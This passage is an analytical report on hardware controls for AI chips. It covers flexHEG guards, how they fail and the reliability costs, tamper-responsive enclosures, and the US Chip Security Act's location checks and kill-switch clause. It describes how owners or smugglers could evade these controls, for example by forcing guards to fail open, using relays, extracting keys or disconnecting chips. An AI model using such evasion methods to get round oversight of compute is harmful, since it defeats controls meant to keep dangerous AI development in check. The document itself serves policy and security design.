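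An owner could try to cheat by stopping just below the limit and reloading the half-trained model as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for data from outside the cluster, or that the guards accept it only after a delay of perhaps three months. Either rule complicates recovery from breakdowns, because training runs recover by loading a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint would need a signed record of its operation count so that the guards could distinguish an honest restart from an attempt to cheat.

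### Why a relay cannot bypass an encrypting interlock

A relay can carry traffic around a failed IPS because the IPS sends out the same kind of traffic it receives, but an interlock that encrypts data changes what passes through it. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor creates a secret session key for its chip's outgoing data and sends the key, encrypted, to the guarantee processors of the chips that may receive the data. The interlock then encrypts everything that leaves the chip and adds a tag, which recipients use to check where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it.

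Suppose that chip A's guard fails and a relay connects the chip straight to the network. Chip A's data goes out unencrypted and without a valid tag, so chip B's interlock rejects it. Chip B's replies arrive encrypted, and chip A has no key to decrypt them. The cable still carries signals in both directions, but neither chip can use the other's data.

Engineers have already designed encryption hardware that behaves like this. *KORD* (2026) describes a simulated hardware design for private computation that uses AES-GCM, the encryption method that Petrie and Aarne suggest for flexHEG. If a message fails authentication, the hardware neither decrypts it nor passes it on.

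An encrypting interlock could fail open only if its designers built in a bypass. They could add a spare encryption engine with its own copy of the keys, or have working guards accept unencrypted data from a chip whose guard has failed. Either bypass would attract attackers, who could try to steal the keys or get their own chips onto the list of exceptions.

Part of the guard can also fail open by accident. The guarantee processor loads the keys into an encryption engine, which could keep running if the processor crashed. The chip would then continue its work unchecked, much as a Cisco firewall can keep forwarding traffic while Snort is down. Other chips would not detect the failure, because the data would still carry valid tags. A watchdog timer could prevent this by erasing the keys whenever the guarantee processor stops responding.

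Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would take about 11%. They also describe a scheme that needs less computing power because it leaves the data unencrypted and puts a genuine signature on only a secret sample of it. A relay could carry this data around a failed guard, but the recipients would soon find signatures missing. The designers would have to decide whether the recipients should then reject the data or only record the problem.

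### The version built into the network card

The quickest way to add an interlock may be to modify or replace the network card, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already swap in cards from other manufacturers, and Amazon uses its own. Many cards can encrypt traffic, and some can read the AI chip's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising component for outside developers to modify, though large cloud companies would have to replace network software and encryption hardware they built themselves.

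However, data can also bypass the network card. In NVIDIA's NVL72 system, the 72 chips in a rack exchange data through separate, faster links. If the card fails, a chip may still be able to work with the others in its rack. That could be enough to run a model for users but not to train a very large one, so the system would be fail-degraded. The rules would also be weaker, because the guard could monitor data that stays within the rack only by reading the chips' memory.

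An interlock beside the chip's memory could monitor much more data than one at the network card, but it would have to work much faster. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, while a leading network card carries about 0.1 terabytes a second. A fault in the memory interlock would stop the chip completely.

The network card also has a reliability advantage. A cluster needs network cards anyway, and they already break down, so a guard that shares a card's circuits reduces the cluster's reliability only through the failures it adds.

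### Faults, refusals and tampering

A flexHEG device can stop a chip for several reasons, and the remedies differ:

| Cause | Effect on the chip | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|
| The guard breaks down or misses a required update | No data reaches the chip, or the guard blocks it | A repair, restart or update |
| The work breaks a rule, or appears to | The guard blocks that work | A change to the work, or an approval |
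| Sensors detect tampering | The device erases its secrets and may destroy the chip | Nothing, if it destroys the chip |

The required updates work like expiring licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guard block its chip if the owner hasn't installed an update for, say, three months. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who developed the original concept, suggests that new rules might go out as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. If each set of rules also expired after ten minutes, owners would have almost no grace period when the update server broke down.

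Petrie and colleagues also describe a fail-degraded option, in which a chip whose rules have expired falls back on a "baseline ruleset". The chip could still work in a small cluster, for example, or run models that the authorities had approved in advance. This would protect owners against a regulator that withheld updates to punish them. But nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it would be permanent.

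Mistaken refusals may be harder to deal with than breakdowns. Suppose each of a cluster's 100,000 guards checks its chip's work once an hour and wrongly reports a violation once in a million checks. The cluster would then have a false alarm every ten hours on average. If the rule misclassified the work, swapping in a spare chip wouldn't help, because the spare's guard would probably refuse the same work. The company could clear itself by showing an inspector what it was doing, but that might reveal trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest it could instead reproduce the error with other work it doesn't mind revealing.

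The guarantee processor could check that a chip is doing the calculations its owner declared by repeating a random sample of them and comparing the answers. A mismatch might mean that the owner lied, or only that the chip made an error. Chips do make such errors, and the processor could help operators find them if an isolated mismatch is treated as a possible fault.

### Destroying a chip after tampering

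The response to tampering is the most extreme form of failing closed. The enclosure contains sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts into it. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, unusual voltages or rapid temperature changes. When the sensors detect an attack, the device erases its secret keys. It may also permanently disable the chip, for instance by burning out many microscopic fuses.

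Dalrymple argues that if someone attacks the hardware physically, "it should fail bricked", meaning that both the chip and its data should become unusable. An owner who breaks open the enclosure has as much time as they like, so if the chip only paused, they could keep working until they had removed the guard. Dalrymple also says that owners should be able to trust the hardware not to restrict their computing except under openly disclosed policies. A false tamper alarm would break that promise irreparably.

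Petrie and colleagues want the tamper sensors and their response to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set them off remotely. With that separation, a bad update like CrowdStrike's might block every chip in a cluster, but engineers could still recover them.

If false alarms were independent and each enclosure had one every 1,000 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, or 0.1%. That loss might be tolerable. But if a data centre's cooling failed, every enclosure in the building would heat up at about the same time, and the enclosures could destroy all their chips at once if their temperature limits were badly chosen. A saboteur might cause such a failure.

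The battery that keeps the sensors working during a power cut poses a similar problem. If the device treats a flat battery as tampering, poor maintenance could destroy a working chip. If it ignores a flat battery, an attacker could wait for the sensors to lose power. A safer compromise might be to block the chip when the battery runs low and destroy the chip only when the sensors detect a break-in.

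A tamper-evident enclosure is less drastic. It fails open, because the chip keeps running after someone tampers with it, but the enclosure keeps a lasting record of the tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking what chips have already done, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. It is not enough to enforce a promise about future use, because an owner willing to break the promise openly would not care about leaving evidence.

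### What broken guards would cost

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG, including that false alarms from tamper sensors and rule checks should be rare and that the guard should not make AI chips substantially less reliable. They put no number on either goal. They roughly guess that AI developers might tolerate an overall extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if it has high-level support.

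An illustrative calculation shows how reliable the guards would have to be to stay within those limits. Take a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each with its own guard, and suppose that a guard runs for an average of 1 million hours (114 years) between failures. Somewhere in the cluster, a guard fails every

1,000,000 hours / 100,000 = 10 hours

Many training runs are synchronised, which means that all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. If each failure halts the whole run for 30 minutes, the cluster loses

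0.5 hours / 10 hours = 5% of its time

Breakdowns alone would then impose the largest burden that Petrie and Aarne think tolerable under regulation, without counting the cost of the guards. Reducing the loss to 1% would require either guards that run for 5 million hours between failures or a cluster that recovers in 6 minutes.

One million hours between failures is already ambitious. Silicom predicts an average of 33 years (about 290,000 hours) between failures for its bypass card, which does a much simpler job. If guards failed that often, the cluster would halt about every 3 hours and lose 17% of its time.

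Several chips could share a guard. With one for every eight chips, the cluster would need only 12,500 guards, and one would fail every 80 hours. The loss would fall to about 0.6%, although each failure would disable eight chips. An attacker who defeated one enclosure would also gain access to eight chips.

If the guards fail open instead, the run continues. With 24 hours to repair each one, the average number out of action is

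100,000 × 24 / 1,000,000 = 2.4

Only 0.0024% of the cluster's chips would be running unchecked at any time. If guards failed only by accident, this loss of control would be negligible and much better than losing 5% of computing time.

The main adversary, however, may be the cluster's owner, who has physical access to all the guards and controls their power and cooling. If the owner finds a way to make one guard fail open, the same method might work on all 100,000, which would remove the control entirely. If the guards fail closed, only a saboteur gains by forcing a failure, as with offline licences.

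### Failure rates in existing clusters

Large AI clusters already break down far more often than once every ten hours. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a report on Meta's clusters, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. A synchronised run would take up to 10 minutes to recover each time, leaving as little as 8 minutes in every 18 (44%) for training.

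Other figures are lower. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Scaled for cluster size, this agrees with the rate for Meta's Llama 3, whose training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs in each server, a common arrangement, that rate would mean one failure every 50 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

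Compared with these figures, the guards in the example seem fairly harmless. A guard failure every 10 hours would increase the number of interruptions by 3% to 8%. If each recovery took 10 minutes, as at Meta, rather than the 30 in the example, the failures would take up 1.7% of the cluster's time. In the worst of these cases, the share left for training would fall from 44% to about 43%.

That conclusion depends on the million-hour assumption, and guards on a busy data path might do much worse. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of the links between network cards and switches. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 of them would have its first failure in less than half an hour. A guard with the same failure rate as these links would fail about 23 times as often as the million-hour guard.

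The causes of existing failures also suggest where a guard processor might fail. In the 32,000-GPU job, faulty memory attached to the GPUs caused 22.9% of interruptions. Faults in devices on the servers' internal connections caused another 18%, and many of those faults came from a bug in the built-in software of storage drives. A guard processor would also have built-in software, and it might depend on the same connections.

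Calculation errors, including ones that triggered no alert, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. A guard that repeated some of the calculations might have found the faulty machines sooner. But if it had treated every wrong result as a rule violation, it would have wrongly flagged a company that was following the rules.

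A component can also slow down without failing. *MCCL* describes network parts that keep working at reduced speed for thousands of training steps. A slow interlock could delay the entire cluster in the same way while its guarantee processor still responded normally to a watchdog. Operators would therefore have to monitor each guard's speed as well as whether it was running.

### Keeping both the run and the check

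The most promising remedy is to isolate the part of the cluster that contains the failed guard. Salpekar and colleagues tested this approach on ordinary GPU failures. They divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192. Each group trained a copy of the same model on different data, and the groups combined their results after every step. When a GPU failed, its group dropped out and the other 11 continued. Once repaired, the group copied the model's current state from a healthy group and rejoined.

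In the test, losing and restoring a group stalled the whole cluster for about three minutes in total. Repairs still took about ten minutes, but for the other seven the cluster ran at eleven-twelfths of its capacity. With a failure every 18 minutes, the share of time spent on useful training rises to

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

compared with 44% if every group has to stop. A guard failure every 10 hours would then cost only about 0.6% of the cluster's time, well within the 1% target. Every chip that kept working would still have a working guard, so the cluster would be fail-degraded without running anything unchecked.

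The engineers could run only one short test at full scale. In a much smaller experiment with 256 GPUs, frequent failures made progress less even but did not noticeably reduce the finished model's quality.

Results from a smaller cluster also suggest that frequent faults need not ruin a training run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a system called ByteRobust, which kept training productive 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. It detected 38,236 obvious failures in that period. The lost 3% averages about six seconds per failure, so most of them cannot have halted the whole cluster for long.

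Keeping spare GPUs on standby shortens the repair. In Meta's system, it greatly sped up the search for replacements, which could take up to five minutes when engineers returned all the GPUs to a common pool and requested a new set. With flexHEG, the spare's guard would also have to exchange keys with its new neighbours. In one version of the design, an outside service must approve these connections. If that service went down, the cluster could not bring in a replacement after the next ordinary GPU failure, perhaps 18 minutes later, and the run could stop even though every guard was working. Operators could avoid this by getting the spares approved in advance or by using the version in which each guard looks up the keys in a local table.

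Spare chips matter more in sealed enclosures because, for security, nobody should open the enclosure to replace a failed chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting more chips in each enclosure than it needs. This works well in systems like the NVL72, where chips connect through central switches. It is harder with the grid layout of Google's chips, where one failed chip disrupts the paths between others.

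*Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) describes a faster recovery method that keeps the model in memory and saves about 18 minutes for each failure it can handle. The monitoring it requires slows training by 0.2%, or nearly three minutes a day. The method works only if the failure comes at a suitable moment in the training step. If 2% of Llama 3's interruptions had come at such a moment, the time saved would have roughly equalled the time lost to monitoring.

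### Several processors for each chip

Another remedy is to give each chip three guarantee processors, preferably from different manufacturers. All three run the same instructions, and if their outputs differ, a majority vote decides the result. One broken processor then can't stop the chip, and one with a hidden backdoor can't approve forbidden work by itself.

The benefit of voting depends on whether a failed processor can be replaced. Suppose each processor again runs for an average of 1 million hours. If technicians replace a failed processor within 24 hours, two of the three processors on the same chip would be down at the same time only about once every eight years across a cluster of 100,000 chips. If a sealed enclosure prevents replacement, failures accumulate. After five years, about 540 chips would have lost at least two processors, about an eighth of the 4,300 that would have stopped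 with one processor each.

Voting also gives little protection against a fault in the shared instructions, such as a badly written rule. The interlock remains a single point of failure unless the designers duplicate it.

Rival countries might prefer an arrangement suggested in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), in which each of two blocs supplies a processor and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor to approve forbidden work. But, as with a licence that every issuer must sign, either bloc could stop the chip alone, deliberately or because its processor broke down. In the 100,000-chip example, the time between failures would halve to 5 hours and the loss would double to 10%. Aarne and Petrie also expect the extra hardware to raise costs, for example from 5% to 10%.

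### A bypass with limits

Some operators may still want to let a few chips run without a working guard. The healthy guards could accept data from such a chip for up to 24 hours and record the exception. They could also limit the cluster to ten exceptions at once. In the example, accidents put an average of 2.4 guards out of action at a time, and the chance that more than ten are down at any given moment is about 1 in 23,000. Needing more than ten exceptions would therefore be strong evidence of a common fault or a forced failure.

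The limit would also keep unchecked computing small. Ten H100s running nonstop for a year could perform about 10²³ useful operations, roughly a thousandth of the 10²⁶ in the example rule, so even an owner who forced failures to keep all ten exceptions in use would gain very little.

The same bypass would be much more dangerous if the guards protected a secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal sensitive data, such as the numbers that make up a trained model. One unguarded chip with access to the model could be enough. The bypass might therefore be acceptable for a rule about total computing power but not for one about keeping a model confidential.

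The bypass would need careful design in either case. The healthy guards have to agree on how many exceptions are active, or an owner could split the cluster and claim ten in each part. The unguarded chip's operations also stop being counted, so the other guards should record the most it could have performed in that time. As with emergency licences, the limit works only if owners can't keep renewing an exception.

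This would add a lot of complexity for a small gain. Isolating one group of chips already reduces the loss from guard failures to about 0.6%, without letting any chip run unchecked. A bypass makes more sense for a small cluster with no spares, particularly if an essential service such as a hospital depends on it.

### Prototypes and replies in 2026

No published prototype appears to combine an encrypting interlock, a guarantee processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure on a leading AI chip, but work on individual parts continues. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton University thesis (Forzani, 2026), presents a hardware module that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted monitor sends it an authenticated signal. Software on the computer cannot bypass the module.

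A switch that waits for a stop command can still fail open if the command doesn't arrive. Petrie and colleagues argue that an owner can always block the command, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device. They therefore regard a permission that expires as the only reliable remote off-switch. A kill switch could achieve the same result by stopping the GPU whenever contact with the monitor was lost, but then a broken monitor would also stop the GPU.

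The enclosure may be the hardest part to get right. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that the company TamperSec is developing enclosures to protect AI hardware from very fine physical modifications, but a job advertisement is weak evidence of how well a product works. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, as an open problem. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they cannot say how much it would cost per chip.

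Guards would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that if manufacturers built the guards into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the work to displace unguarded ones at the forefront of AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also notes that older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none, and it treats flexHEG as one layer of protection among several. During those years, an owner who wanted to avoid the rules might not need to force a guard to fail, because they could use a cluster of older chips that have no guards.

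## The Chip Security Act: a chip control that need not stop the chip

An AI chip with an expired offline licence or a broken flexHEG guard would stop working. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would instead require some way of detecting whether smugglers have taken exported AI chips to countries such as China. A chip would keep running whatever the check found, so the check would be closer to a passive tap than to an inline device.

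Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters now hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Huizenga had also offered it as an amendment to the previous year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*).

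In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would add the bill and two other chip measures to their version of the defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's remained stalled, according to MeriTalk. The chip measures still needed approval from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Scott first signalled support on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that negotiators might release the combined package within days.

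As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law, and its final wording may differ from earlier versions. The most detailed earlier version is an amendment Huizenga drafted in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

### How a location check works

The June amendment lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms: periodic audits at the site where the chips should be, periodic statements from a trusted company that it still has them, "ping-based" location checks, or anything else that gives good evidence. Commerce can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

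A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has 1,000 American AI chips, and a trusted "landmark" server stands in the same city. A typical design would work like this:

1. The server sends a chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
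4. The server calculates the greatest distance the message could have travelled in that time.

Since no signal travels faster than light,

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 2 milliseconds after a request is sent is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, in southern China, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a request from Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away.

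A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little. If a congested network stretches the round trip to 20 milliseconds for a chip that has not moved, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, including Shenzhen, and the server cannot confirm its location. A missing reply is just as ambiguous, because the chip may be in China, a firewall may be blocking the message, or the server may have a fault.

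The check also depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could send fast replies from an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware, so a ping-based check might have to rely on whatever protection chips already have for the key.

Audits do not depend on the chip, but they leave long gaps between checks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could borrow chips to fill the empty racks. Even with honest annual counts, chips removed the day after one count could go unnoticed for almost 12 months.

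### What happens after a failed check

Suppose the 1,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur stop answering. Under the June amendment, events could run as follows:

1. The chips keep working, because no provision makes their operation depend on the check.
2. The people responsible get a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. Commerce would set the details in its final rule.
3. If the mechanism still cannot confirm that the chips have not gone to a forbidden destination, someone may have to report this to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls.
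4. Commerce may check the chips' ownership and location, demand information from the companies involved, and penalise violations under existing export control law.

Commerce's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement but does not have to. Without one, a failed check might produce only an entry in a company's log.

Under this arrangement, accidental failures do little harm. If the landmark server breaks down, every chip that relies on it fails its check at once, but no hospital loses access to its AI model and no training run halts. However long the repair takes, the outage leads to a report at most. An offline licence, by contrast, protects owners from such an outage only until its grace period ends.

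It also makes forced failures easy. A smuggler can disconnect the chips from the internet and keep training a model over the data centre's internal links. The café thief who blocks a browser's revocation check gains in a similar way, but with soft-fail no one notices. A chip that stops responding leaves a gap in the server's records, which the smuggler cannot easily hide without a stolen key.

A location check that isn't designed to stop a chip could still stop one by accident. Ping-based checks need software or firmware on or near the chip, and a bad update could crash the chip, just as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers. Commerce or the chipmaker could limit this risk by requiring staged updates and keeping the location software separate from the software that runs the chip. Audits avoid the risk because they don't need such software.

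### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Geofencing makes a chip work only inside a permitted area, so a geofenced chip would need a rule for what to do when it could not determine its location. If the chip stopped working whenever this happened, a broken landmark server could shut down compliant data centres.

The June amendment addresses both geofencing and kill switches in a rule of construction, a clause on how officials and courts should read the rest of a law. Under this clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require, among other things, any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

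The clause only prevents anyone from reading the section as an order to require a kill switch. It does not forbid the commerce secretary to require one, as a ban would, and it leaves chipmakers free to install their own.

Another limit in the list that follows is that nothing directs the secretary to restrict enforcement powers under other laws. A future secretary might therefore try to require a kill switch as a condition of an export licence. The amendment does not settle whether existing law permits that.

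The amendment also leaves Commerce a little room to require a kill switch. Commerce would have to study ways to strengthen the first mechanisms, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips. Preventing use goes further than detecting smuggling, and a kill switch is one way to do it. But if Commerce relied on this wording to require one, a chipmaker could reply that Congress had specifically named kill switches as something the section does not call for, and a court might well find that persuasive.

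The original bills left room for controls that stop the chip. The *Chip Security Act*, as Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included slowing or disabling them. It would also have required Commerce to study ways of verifying a chip's workload, as a flexHEG guard would. Neither item appears in the June 2026 amendment.

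### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which adds a role for the secretary of defense in the later studies. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text, made the first large changes.

| Provision | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
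|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the first mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location, with audits and company certifications among the options | Verify reliably whether chips have gone to a forbidden destination |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce judges appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
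| Reports | Exporters must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same, with a later deadline for the rule | Commerce may require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Waiver | None | Allowed, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Allowed, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Clause on kill switches | None | Included | Included |

The later deadlines matter most for the stronger mechanisms. The May 2025 bills gave Commerce a year to study them and two more to require any it considered appropriate, so any requirement would have come within three years of enactment. The June amendment allows two years for the first study and two more for any requirement. It also orders further studies in each of the next three years, so a requirement based on the last study could come seven years after enactment. Rehman guesses that pressure from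 the semiconductor industry lengthened the deadlines, and notes that Commerce could still act sooner.

The first requirement has also become more flexible. Under the committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, Commerce had to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June amendment, it has to do so only to the extent consistent with recommendations it must send to Congress within 210 days of enactment. If Commerce recommended only audits, a chipmaker could argue that the law required no ping-based checks.

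The June amendment made the reporting duty optional but lowered the evidence needed to trigger it. The 2025 version would have required an exporter to report "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The 1,000 chips' failure to respond might not have counted, since it has many innocent explanations. Under the amendment, a mechanism's failure to confirm that the chips have stayed out of forbidden destinations can be enough. If Commerce chooses to require these reports, its investigators will hear about suspicious chips earlier, but they will also hear about many broken network connections.

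Unlike a bypass on a device, the waiver removes the requirement to have a check. In the July 2025 draft, Commerce could use the waiver only after it had issued a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods, and found that the rule had not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips.

To grant a waiver under the June amendment, the secretary must determine that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export control powers have not solved the problem of foreign chips that lack them. Congress would then get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. These conditions make a quiet or hasty waiver difficult. The reason for the waiver is mainly commercial. If buyers can easily get foreign chips without the mechanisms, the law may reduce American sales without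 reducing smuggling much.

### Availability and the other objections

In an August 2025 blog post, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building a kill switch into the company's GPUs would create a weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. The GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, among many other machines. The clause on kill switches was already in the draft of 15 July, so the post did not prompt it, though NVIDIA may have made the same argument to lawmakers privately.

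The June amendment largely resolves the availability problem illustrated by the scanner and the radar. The chip keeps running after a failed check, and the rules cover only products designed or marketed for data centres, which would exclude most chips inside hospital equipment. A hospital that sends its scans to a model in a foreign data centre could still depend on a covered chip, but a missed ping would not stop that chip.

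Report-only enforcement only partly answers Reber's security argument about hackers. An attacker who took over the landmark server could not use it to shut down chips that had no shutdown function, but might still learn where valuable chips were or exploit a flaw in the location software. The amendment calls for Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms, and states that nothing directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

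Privacy is a concern even if no one breaks in. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. A foreign company might object to telling the US government where its computing capacity is, and some countries restrict the export of such data. The amendment tells Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in those countries.

Foreign buyers may also distrust the chip because of what a later update could do. A customer who accepts location software today has no guarantee that the next version will not include geofencing, and a clause that stops short of banning it offers limited reassurance. The customer might buy a Chinese chip instead. Letting the chip run after a failed check does not resolve this concern about trust and sales.

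Supporters think the checks could increase sales. The original bills stated that better detection of smuggling might allow the United States to relax some export controls and send larger shipments to more countries. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend such changes. A country that cannot now buy the most advanced chips freely might accept a location check in return for easier access.

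The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, mainly over its feasibility. The association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gives a different account of NVIDIA's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster's summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that they never put anything in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.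 Because the account comes from a supporter of the bill, it is moderate evidence at best.

NVIDIA's later conduct makes it more plausible. According to Faisal, the company announced on 30 November that some of its overseas cloud customers would have to install Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA program that can track chips so that US officials can audit them. But Foster and the industry association may be talking about different things. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is fairly easy, but doing so reliably when the owner is trying to defeat the check is much harder, and the announcement is little evidence that NVIDIA can do that.

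The bill's supporters mostly talk about detection, which doesn't require stopping the chip. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the bill would require mechanisms "to detect chip smuggling". Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

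### What a report can achieve

A report that a chip has been smuggled can stop the next shipment, even though it cannot retrieve the chip. Suppose a front company in Kuala Lumpur buys 500 chips at the start of each month and sends them straight to China. Without location checks, investigators take two years to notice, and by then the company has diverted 12,000 chips.

With ping-based checks, the first 500 chips go missing almost at once. The company gets 30 days to repair the supposed fault, and Commerce takes another 60 days to investigate and block further sales. By then the company has received three batches, or 1,500 chips, so the check has prevented seven-eighths of the smuggling. If the repair time were 90 days instead of 30, the company would get two more batches.

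The 1,500 chips keep working in China until they fail, whereas an offline licence would eventually stop them. Report-only enforcement is therefore better for breaking up a smuggling business than for stopping a dangerous training run already under way.

A yearly audit would be much less effective in this example. If the first batch left just after an inspection, the company could receive 12 batches, or 6,000 chips, before the next one. Surprise visits would shorten the average delay, but inspectors would have to visit more often.

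The repair time also helps investigators by reducing false reports. Suppose that in one month 1,000 chips abroad fail their checks for innocent reasons and smugglers divert another 500. If every failure led to an immediate report, only a third of the reports would concern smuggled chips. If owners fixed 95% of the innocent failures within 30 days, only 50 of those would be reported, and about 91% of reports would concern smuggled chips. Investigators could also look for many chips from the same buyer that stop responding at the same time and stay offline after the buyer's network has recovered.

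All this depends on someone acting on the report. At Equifax, inspection had lapsed for months before anyone responded, and a location alarm could likewise be ignored if Commerce had too few investigators or did not want to upset a friendly government. The company making the report may also delay it for fear of losing a customer. An automatic report from the landmark server to Commerce would prevent that delay, but it would also send the government more data about honest owners.

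Penalties work best on companies with something to lose. A cloud provider that wants to buy more chips has good reason to answer questions about the ones it already has. But a front company can close and reopen under another name, so Commerce would have to trace its owners and suppliers. The amendment gives Commerce access to some of the information it would need, including who is currently using each chip.

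Smugglers could also avoid the check by buying chips inside the United States. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips there, and a smuggler is unlikely to add a location mechanism before shipping one abroad. Without the mechanism, no server would ping the chip, so there would be no missed reply to reveal that it had moved.
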